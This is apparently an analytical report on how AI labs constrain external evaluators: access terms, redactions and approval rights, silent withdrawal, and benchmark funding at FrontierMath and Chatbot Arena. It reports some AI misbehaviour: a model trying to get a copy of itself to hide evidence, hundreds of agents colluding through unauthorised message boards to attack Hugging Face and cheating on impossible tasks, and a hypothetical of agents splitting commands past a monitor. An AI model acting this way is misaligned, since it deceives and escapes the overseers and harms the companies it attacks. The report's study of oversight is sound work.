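METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The table compares the terms and scope of the two evaluations as METR described them, with the details for Claude Opus 5.5 taken from METR (2026).

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Standard non-disclosure agreement, no fee | Unpaid agreement to assess effects on AI research and development |
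| Access | Final version, version without guardrails and raw chain of thought, plus a setup guide and answers to a risk questionnaire | Use of the model over 10 business days |
| Tests | METR's standard set of software tasks | Five tasks, including a contest in training a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments |
| Main question | How capable is the model at software and research tasks? | Would the model dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and had AI already done so during its development? |
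| Alignment (whether the model's aims and behaviour match what people intend) | Not METR's focus, though it noted cheating and concealment | Outside the scope of METR's summary |
| Lab's role in the text | OpenAI had to review and approve it | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final version |

In both cases METR mainly assessed capability. It found that Opus 5.5 was a moderate improvement on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, not a sudden leap. METR also thought Opus 5.5 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. One reason for caution about the model's abilities was that, on long tasks, it showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid. Evaluators can sometimes get round such weaknesses with better instructions, so a longer test might have produced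 a higher estimate, or it might have confirmed the first one.

The narrow scope matters when a lab cites the result. Anthropic concluded in its system card that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its researchers, and added that external testing had produced "findings consistent with this determination". That is fair, but METR had written that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

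Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The next sentence says that Opus 5.5 was the best-performing model so far on Anthropic's own audit of its models' behaviour. A hurried reader could conclude that METR had vouched for the model's behaviour, which it had not.

More days would not have resolved METR's worry that training might teach future models to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults. A clean result could mean that the lab had fixed the model, or that the model had become better at evading detection. METR thought it impossible to tell which in a traditional pre-deployment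 evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their working conditions in unusual detail, including how the terms of access changed during the investigation and how their understanding changed as a result.

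The investigators' July 29 agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was sensible because many of the benchmark's tasks turned out to be impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but its answer could also shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

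The agreement excluded three other topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had also described the access needed to study training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that investigators would use AI to search the training data for similar incidents and might remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changed. The agreement also ruled out any judgement on OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

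OpenAI also chose the period, June 26 to July 13. It said it chose the first date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents later used as a message board, and the second because it was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. A reader who looked only at the chosen period could think the incident was more isolated than it was.

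#### From two days to six

The original plan allowed two days on site, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI then invited the investigators back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample is good for studying the attack, but it can miss relevant agents and make attackers seem more typical than they were.

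In their second report to OpenAI, the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again on August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the company had used a simpler search, meant to find every agent that had interacted with the main message board during the incident. The combined set contained about 1,300 transcripts.

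The investigators tested the coverage of their transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they had captured slightly more than 90% of that activity.

The extra material corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had seen the word "PHASEONE" in many messages and thought it meant a stage of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They expanded and revised the report substantially after each return visit. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the investigators might have published a less accurate report even without being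 lenient.

#### Usage limits and missing models

There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise it, using about $400,000 of free credits over the six days. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking initially hindered this work, and the investigators considered it crucial that the company removed them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit at their request, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

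Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. Assuming an average of 5 million, reading all of them once would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest. On a two-day visit, that difference determines how many theories an investigator can check against the full record.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query, and higher limits would not have changed that. The investigators could study what the model had done but couldn't put it in a new situation to see what it would do. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

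The remaining 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also helping with the analysis. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They feared that its summaries were too favorable to those agents or exaggerated how well the agents had worked together, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. They checked what they could by hand but had to rely on it substantially.

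#### Redactions and edits

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from agents' chains of thought, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version because it considered the material intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used.

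According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. This helps readers see where to be careful, but they still have to trust the investigators' view of what was important.

OpenAI commented on more than confidential information. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They don't show the earlier wording, so readers can't tell whether these edits made the report milder or just better. Authors often revise drafts after comments from people who know the subject, but these commenters worked for the company under investigation.

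The investigators' fear of discouraging future invitations also influenced their judgement during this process, but they stood by their conclusions on the questions in scope. They thought OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had set a strong precedent by bringing them in while its own investigation was still under way.

Readers have good reason to believe Wijk and colleagues, who published the size of the gaps in their data, listed the questions they had not examined and admitted the pressure on their own judgement. But their assurance covers only the questions in the agreement. It doesn't extend to the months of training before June 26 or to whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. They also couldn't vouch for the claims in OpenAI's own report, which drew on their work, because they did not see the report before it came out.

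### Why labs limit access

Labs have legitimate reasons for many of these limits, and security is the strongest. A model without safeguards is valuable to criminals, and every additional person with access gives them another way to get it. A thief stole a METR key for public models, and the theft of a key for an unreleased model without safeguards could have done much more harm. OpenAI also acted reasonably when it shut down a model that had just attacked another company, even though this ruled out experiments that might have explained the attack.

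Outside testing also takes up lab staff's time. Anthropic said that its early work with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. Someone who claimed to have taken part recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models just when METR needed to use them heavily and reliably, and that the contacts on both sides kept changing. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who were also busy with the incident.

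Release schedules shift, and the final version of a model may be ready only shortly before launch, which leaves an evaluator little time to test it. A lab can allow more time by sharing an early version, but the evaluator is then testing a different model from the one released. Delaying the release would allow more time with the final version, but the lab would lose sales and might fall behind a competitor. An evaluator can reduce the problem by practising on an early version and then repeating its most important tests on the final one.

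Labs also want to protect trade secrets, including raw chains of thought and details of training. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to restrict what evaluators publish or where they read sensitive records, but a weaker reason to stop them from seeing the records at all, because a confidentiality agreement and a supervised room already provide some protection.

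None of these reasons prevents a lab from disclosing the terms of access. The number of days, the model version, the usage limits and the excluded questions would rarely help a thief or a competitor. OpenAI accepted the disclosure of most of these details in the Hugging Face case, where the investigators published their dates, usage limits and a list of what they had not been allowed or able to examine. Before agreeing to start, an evaluator could ask for the right to publish the same details.

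## How labs and evaluators settle what is published

The agreement that gives an evaluator access to a model usually also sets how much control the lab has over the report. Some agreements only let the lab point out mistakes, while others let it block publication. An evaluator accepts these terms before it knows what it will find, so a clause that looked harmless at the start can become important if the results are bad.

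### Four rights over a draft

A right to correct facts lets the lab read a draft and point out errors, but the evaluator decides what to change. A right to redact lets the lab remove only information in listed categories, such as trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. If the lab has a right to approve the text, the evaluator can publish nothing until the lab agrees. The lab may also be able to withdraw from the test without the public learning that it took place.

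Suppose Fairlight, the invented charity from earlier sections, has tested a lab's monitoring system, which is meant to catch misbehaving AI agents. Fairlight writes in its draft that agents got a forbidden action past the monitor in 14 of 20 attempts by splitting their commands into small pieces. The lab dislikes this sentence, and its options depend on its rights over the draft.

| The lab's right | What the lab can do about the sentence | What readers see |
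|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Show that someone had left the monitor off during one of the 14 successes | 13 of 19 attempts, with the method |
| Redact listed categories | Remove the method because attackers could copy it | The figures without the method, and a note about the gap if the agreement allows one |
| Approve the text | Withhold approval until Fairlight writes that agents "sometimes" got past the monitor | A milder sentence, with no sign of the change |
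| End the exercise unseen | Withdraw from the project | Nothing |

In practice these rights can overlap. A lab that can redact any "non-public information" and decides what counts has almost as much control as a lab with a right to approve, because nearly everything in a report on an unreleased model is non-public. On the other hand, a lab with a right to approve may use it only to correct facts and protect secrets. Readers then lose little from the review itself, but they can't confirm this, and the evaluator wrote its draft knowing that the lab could refuse it.

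### The confidentiality clause

The contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Technology companies typically impose such terms on the firms they work with. How much the clause restricts an evaluator depends on what counts as confidential.

OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. In one, an evaluator may use its results in research publications if the use is not commercial, the publication discloses no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing beforehand. The excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them.

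Releasing the model changes this, because the definition covers only versions still unreleased on the proposed publication date. But OpenAI sometimes gives evaluators versions with fewer safeguards, which it may never release. Results from those versions can stay confidential long after the launch.

Another excerpt makes the agreement's own terms confidential, so the evaluator would need permission to tell readers how much control the lab had. A third, more generous excerpt appears to come from a different kind of agreement. It lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model without OpenAI's approval. Most of the other restrictions, except those on trade secrets, lapse after two years, but OpenAI will probably have replaced the model by then.

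OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpt on research publications doesn't limit its grounds for refusal to these two. An evaluator that signs such an agreement has to trust OpenAI not to refuse drafts for other reasons.

OpenAI also offers to pay all its outside assessors or cover some of their costs of using its models, for instance with credits, but some decline. OpenAI states that payment never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct financial pressure, though an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Declining payment doesn't give an evaluator more control over its text, as METR's unpaid work on GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

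Confidentiality also affects what evaluators say outside their reports. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on labs. They may state that METR found one lab's model better than another's at a type of task, but should avoid blanket remarks, such as saying that no lab is close to a given ability. METR also warns them against confirming that it does not have access to something, since this can reveal information by exclusion. These rules are sensible for an organisation that holds several competitors' secrets, but they also mean that readers are unlikely to learn informally what a published report left out.

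### What happens to a draft

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes how METR and Anthropic went through the usual steps for the Claude Opus 4.6 report. On February 11, 2026, Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft with its proposed redactions marked. They discussed it in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. The next day, METR sent both an updated review and the first one for Anthropic to check before publication.

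The discussion changed METR's review more than the redactions did. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones. It settled others through private correspondence. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the tasks on which it trains the model, for anything that would reward the model for seeking power. METR first considered the lack of information about this scan a significant problem, but downgraded it to a minor one when Anthropic privately shared more results. METR did publish one awkward detail from that exchange. The scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and Anthropic had given those a basic human check instead. Readers can see that METR changed its mind and roughly why, but they can't examine the results that persuaded it.

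Labs should improve their work in response to a review, but if only the final version appears, readers don't learn how good the work was before outsiders looked at it. METR dealt with this in March by adding an appendix that listed the objections it had removed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research. It published both its original and its updated review and recommended the original, which was critical of Anthropic's evidence. Publishing both versions is a good way to handle a lab's right to correct facts, because the lab gets its corrections and readers can see what they changed.

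#### Two small edits

The agreement for the sabotage review limited Anthropic's editorial control mainly to redacting sensitive information, and it allowed METR to say whether anything had been redacted. METR changed only one passage, an objection to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to be very unlikely to have dangerous aims of its own. METR had learned privately how much the scale and training had changed between the two models, and thought the difference might be too large for the argument to be reassuring. It rephrased the objection to reveal less about those changes.

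METR considered the objection minor and says none of its major conclusions relied on the missing information. Readers know that the two sides disagree but not how large the changes were, so they cannot tell who is right.

OpenAI requested the second edit. In 2025, METR reviewed how the company had tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss for dangerous purposes. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In one of the six, it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for when a model's dangerous abilities count as "High" under the company's safety policy. In its draft, METR compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier version to show how the company had responded to this recommendation. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats the content of unreleased drafts as confidential.

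METR (2025) made the edit and disclosed it in a footnote. It kept its criticism that OpenAI had not published the criteria, and added that the company later claimed to have internal thresholds but did not share them. OpenAI had the right to approve the whole text and seems to have used that right narrowly. But the comparison concerned the only urgent recommendation that, in METR's judgment, OpenAI had not fully carried out, so readers lost evidence on the point where the company's response was weakest. This may be a coincidence, since a rule against quoting drafts would have applied to any of the 17 recommendations.

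#### When the two sides disagree

If a lab has a right to approve a report and the evaluator won't accept an edit, the report stays unpublished, which favours the lab. Anthropic could both veto the sabotage review and redact parts of it. But it let METR say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR says it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

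Some newer agreements set out what happens in a dispute. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations would carry out assessments inside the company. One is Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. It can take a disagreement about redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, Transluce can raise it with the committee directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

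Sending the dispute to the committee is better than leaving it to the managers whose work is under review, and the committee will at least know what is being withheld from the public. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the foundation's board. The agreement, as Transluce describes it, does not provide for an outside arbitrator.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If Transluce finds a serious fault in that model, it can report it only to OpenAI and the committee.

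Apollo Research agreed to similar terms but obtained an explicit limit on redactions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

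The ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable may be hard to enforce. An unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will usually contain something confidential, and OpenAI can give that as its reason for removing the finding. Apollo's best protection is probably its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. This right lets Apollo warn readers that a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see, but it doesn't restore that evidence.

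### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had more freedom in its joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI than most earlier agreements allowed evaluators. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. The labs also shared information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

METR first wrote a private report for each lab. Each lab then decided which parts of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR used what remained to write the public report, which appeared in May. METR sent the participants a draft one week before the planned publication date. METR says it did this to notify them, not to seek their approval, although it made minor edits in response to comments to correct details or add information.

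The order of these steps matters because once a lab has allowed METR to use a fact, METR can draw any conclusion from it. If the labs had also been entitled to approve the text, they could have accepted every fact and then argued about the conclusions.

However, the labs could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. If METR had learned, for example, that one lab checked only a tenth of its agents' activity, and the finding had been anonymized, readers would have known that the gap existed but not which company to press to close it.

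METR could argue against a redaction, but it set a relatively high bar for doing so. It noted redactions in the text only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. This could make a claim look weaker than it was, because METR had seen supporting evidence that readers had not.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered weak and marginal, which is good practice if the evaluator treats flattering claims the same way. METR doesn't mention leaving out any flattering claims, so readers can't tell whether it was equally strict with both. If it wasn't, the report may be somewhat too favorable to the labs even though every sentence is accurate. Several weak signs of the same fault can also be stronger evidence together than any one of them alone.

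METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A ranking could have discouraged labs from joining, and small differences in what each lab disclosed could have made it unfair. But a finding about all four companies as a group gives little help to a government that wants to know which one to inspect first. The weakest lab also faces less pressure to improve if readers can't identify it.

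METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It recommends that future assessments, by METR or anyone else, set clearer standards for what the evaluator and the public should learn. METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026.

### How silent exit biases the results

The four labs that METR named all stayed in its assessment. But METR let labs withdraw silently, so if a fifth lab had joined and then left, the public would not have learned of it.

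In a hypothetical example, six labs let an evaluator test their monitoring. The evaluator stages bad behaviour by AI agents and records how much of it each lab catches. The labs catch 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 50% and 40%, an average of about 73%. The two lowest-scoring labs see their results privately and withdraw. The evaluator then publishes accurate reports on the other four, which average 87.5%. A reader who takes these labs as typical of the industry will overestimate the average catch rate by about 14 percentage points.

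The size of the error is:

Error = f × (S − L)

Here f is the share of labs that left, S is the average result of those that stayed, and L is the average result of those that left. In the example, f is one third, S is 87.5 and L is 45, so the error is 14.2 points. Readers know only S. The same four reports could have come from an exercise that no lab left, and the error would then be zero. If the two missing labs had caught only 10% and 20% of the bad behaviour, the true average would be 63% and the error 24 points. If two strong labs had left because they were short of staff, the published reports would make the industry look slightly worse than it was.

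Even a little disclosure would help. If the evaluator could say that six labs had started and two had left, readers could work out that the average for all six lay between 58% and 92%, depending on whether the missing labs caught none of the bad behaviour or all of it. That range is wide, but it would stop readers from treating 87.5% as the industry's average. But there are so few leading labs that people could often guess which ones had left.

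The option to leave can also influence reports on labs that stay. In METR's pilot, a lab could still withdraw when it began discussing which information METR could disclose. If METR had insisted on including a damaging detail, it might have lost everything the lab had contributed. METR doesn't report that any lab threatened to withdraw, but the risk may be one more reason to accept a redaction.

A stricter rule might have produced a different bias, because labs that expected bad results could have refused to join. But an evaluator can make refusals visible by publishing a list of the companies it invited. Letting labs withdraw without being named was a reasonable concession to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt. It is harder to justify once labs know what the exercise involves. An evaluator could then let them withdraw only before testing starts, or reserve the right to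 name any lab that leaves later.

### Redaction statements

Evaluators can tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. The Frontier Risk Report opens with a "redaction summary statement" in which METR says that no redacted information from any participant was important to its conclusions, except where noted otherwise. The report on the Hugging Face incident has a similar statement. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

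METR examined redactions in more detail when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. In this case Anthropic had removed passages from its own report, and METR, which had the full text, judged whether that was reasonable. It used four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
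- Materiality: whether any missing passage mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed five passages and labeled four of the removals as protecting intellectual property. METR thought these labels appropriate, though it pointed out that one of the four passages was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR wanted its label to mention operational security too. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

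This tells readers much more than a one-sentence assurance. They learn how many passages are missing and why, and that METR was willing to disagree with the lab on small points. A lab also has a reason to redact less if it knows an outsider will compare the two versions and publish an opinion.

Both kinds of statement depend on the evaluator's honesty and judgement. If readers trust METR, they can be fairly confident that the missing text doesn't contradict the published conclusions. But they can't be sure they would have reached the same conclusions, because a detail METR thought unimportant might have changed their minds. Readers with a different question, such as which lab has the weakest monitoring, may be missing the information they need.

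A redaction statement also covers only information that the evaluator had and then removed, so it doesn't cover records that the lab never shared. METR stated a similar limit in the sabotage review, saying that it did not assess whether Anthropic should have published various things it had told METR in private correspondence. Nor does a redaction statement cover claims that the evaluator decided not to make, so METR's assurance about redactions in the Frontier Risk Report doesn't apply to the unflattering claims METR left out.

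Another problem arises if the evaluator adjusts its conclusions to fit the evidence it can publish. Fairlight might privately believe that a lab's monitoring is poor but, after losing its best evidence to redaction, conclude only that the monitoring has room for improvement. It could then truthfully state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions. To guard against this, an evaluator can write down its conclusions before the lab sees the draft and later disclose whether any changed. METR did something close to this when it published both versions of its May review.

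A lab's right to approve an evaluator's statement affects how much weight readers can give it. METR disclosed the edit to its gpt-oss review in a post that OpenAI had to approve, so OpenAI could have objected to the disclosure as well. METR didn't need anyone's approval for its statement in the Frontier Risk Report, so readers can give that statement more weight.

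## Paid benchmarks and leaderboards

Labs give evaluators free tokens and early access, but evaluators can do favours for labs too. Labs want high scores to show their customers. An organisation that makes a benchmark or runs a leaderboard can help by showing a lab the questions in advance, letting it test several versions of a model in private, or leading with the more flattering of two results. None of these favours requires falsifying a score. Some of these organisations also take money from the labs.

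### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems unpublished, because a model that has seen a problem in training may repeat the answer instead of working it out. On December 20, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and claimed that it scored about 25% on the benchmark. At the same time, Epoch AI revised its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support. Nobody had publicly mentioned OpenAI's role until then, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

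In January 2025, after contributors and others had complained, Epoch AI explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI didn't mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

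The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email. According to the LessWrong post, most of them seemed to believe that the questions would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing who had provided the money or that OpenAI had access to the data. Staff had told some mathematicians that a lab was paying, but had not named it.

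Epoch AI later added that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible if the contract kept only OpenAI's identity and its access confidential. In that case, OpenAI's terms explain why contributors didn't learn the company's name, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling many of them that a lab was paying at all. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had told only the contributors who explicitly asked, and he called this a mistake.

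### What OpenAI's access may have changed

OpenAI could have misused the problems by training a model on them, or by testing many experimental models on them and keeping the training methods that produced the best scores. The second would also make the benchmark less reliable, even if no model was ever trained on the problems.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Readers of the post replied that a verbal agreement is hard to enforce and that this one didn't cover using the problems to guide model development. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not trained on the data or used it to guide the development of o3. The critics offered no evidence against this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, personally believed the 25% score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on problems OpenAI had not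 seen.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, argued that a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. The set of 50 fell short of that, because OpenAI would receive the problems, though not the solutions. A company that has the questions can pay specialists to answer them. Withholding the solutions still prevents accidental leaks, so cheating would take deliberate effort.

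Later results give some indirect evidence. In 2026 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro before its release. By then FrontierMath had a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder set, Tier 4. OpenAI had commissioned both. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems Epoch AI held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 (OpenAI had the problems but not the solutions) |
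| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 (OpenAI had neither) |

If access had raised the scores, the model should have done better on the problems in the first column. It did in Tiers 1–3, but in Tier 4 it did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the samples are small. With only 53 problems held out in Tiers 1–3, only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison therefore gives no sign of large-scale cheating, but it could easily miss a small advantage.

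Epoch AI has acknowledged that OpenAI had exclusive access to the problems and that their contract kept this secret for a time. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but Sevilla conceded that its exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". If o3's score was legitimate, OpenAI got less credit for it because of the arrangement it had paid for.

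### What Epoch AI discloses now

Epoch AI now discloses on the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also publishes a list of projects with AI companies, without prices. The 2026 entries include a "FrontierMath Data Audit" with OpenAI and an evaluation of a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath.

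In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Errors on this scale suggest another advantage for a lab with exclusive access to the solutions. It can see when its model lost a point because the official answer is wrong and ask for a correction, which its competitors can't do. The correction may help every model that had the right answer, but the lab with access decides which errors to look for.

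Epoch AI has promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access. It already has a similar policy for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems. It charges a fee for the programs that check proposed solutions, and commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively. This should stop one lab from buying an advantage over the others, but it doesn't make Epoch AI financially independent of the labs as a group, because they would still be paying for the benchmark they want to do well on.

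### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the leaderboard Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, write the questions themselves, so no sponsor can buy them in advance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the largest labs had gained an advantage anyway. These labs could test many unreleased versions of a model at once, see the scores privately and publish only one. They also received far more of the visitors' questions and votes than other developers.

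The paper's data cover about 2 million comparisons, or "battles", and 243 models from 42 developers. (Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* gives 2.8 million.) Unreleased models appear on the site under code names, and Arena leaves their battles out of the data it publishes. To count these models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them.

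*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in March, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the three months, and the academic labs had none. These are estimates, because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. According to the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was tuned to please human judges and was different from the one Meta released. BetaKit reported that the leaderboard's organisers said this "did not match what we expect from model providers" and changed their policy.

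Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from its share of the battles. Google had 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a combined 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some models much more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%.

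Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It also disputed a claim that open-source models had only 8.8% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define open models differently. The paper attributes 8.9% of the data to 41 fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

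Arena data are useful to a lab because some questions recur. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training material. They compared each copy with a small model from Meta on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons. The other two won 42.7% and 49.9%, but neither improved on a general knowledge test.

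Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI model judging the answers, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. This is a fair objection to treating the 112% gain as a gain in Arena scores. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask without becoming more knowledgeable.

Many of the paper's authors had an interest of their own because they worked at Cohere, which sells AI models. Its Command A model ranked 19th on the leaderboard at the time. The paper discloses that Cohere had submitted models and describes how this experience led to the study. Readers have reason to check the paper's claims about Cohere's larger competitors with some care, and much of the underlying data is public.

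### Choosing the best of 27 scores

Suppose a lab submits 27 equally good variants. Their scores will still differ, because each variant meets different visitors and questions. If the lab keeps the variant with the highest score, it keeps the luckiest one. Write μ for the variants' true rating and σ for the standard deviation of the measurement noise, which is the typical size of the luck in one score. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the expected best score among N variants is:

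Expected best score = μ + c × σ

The number c depends only on N. It is 0 for a single variant, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. On average, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants therefore scores about two standard deviations above its true rating.

For a model that faces equally strong opponents, σ on Arena's scale is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

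| Equally good variants | Expected excess after 1,000 votes each | Expected excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
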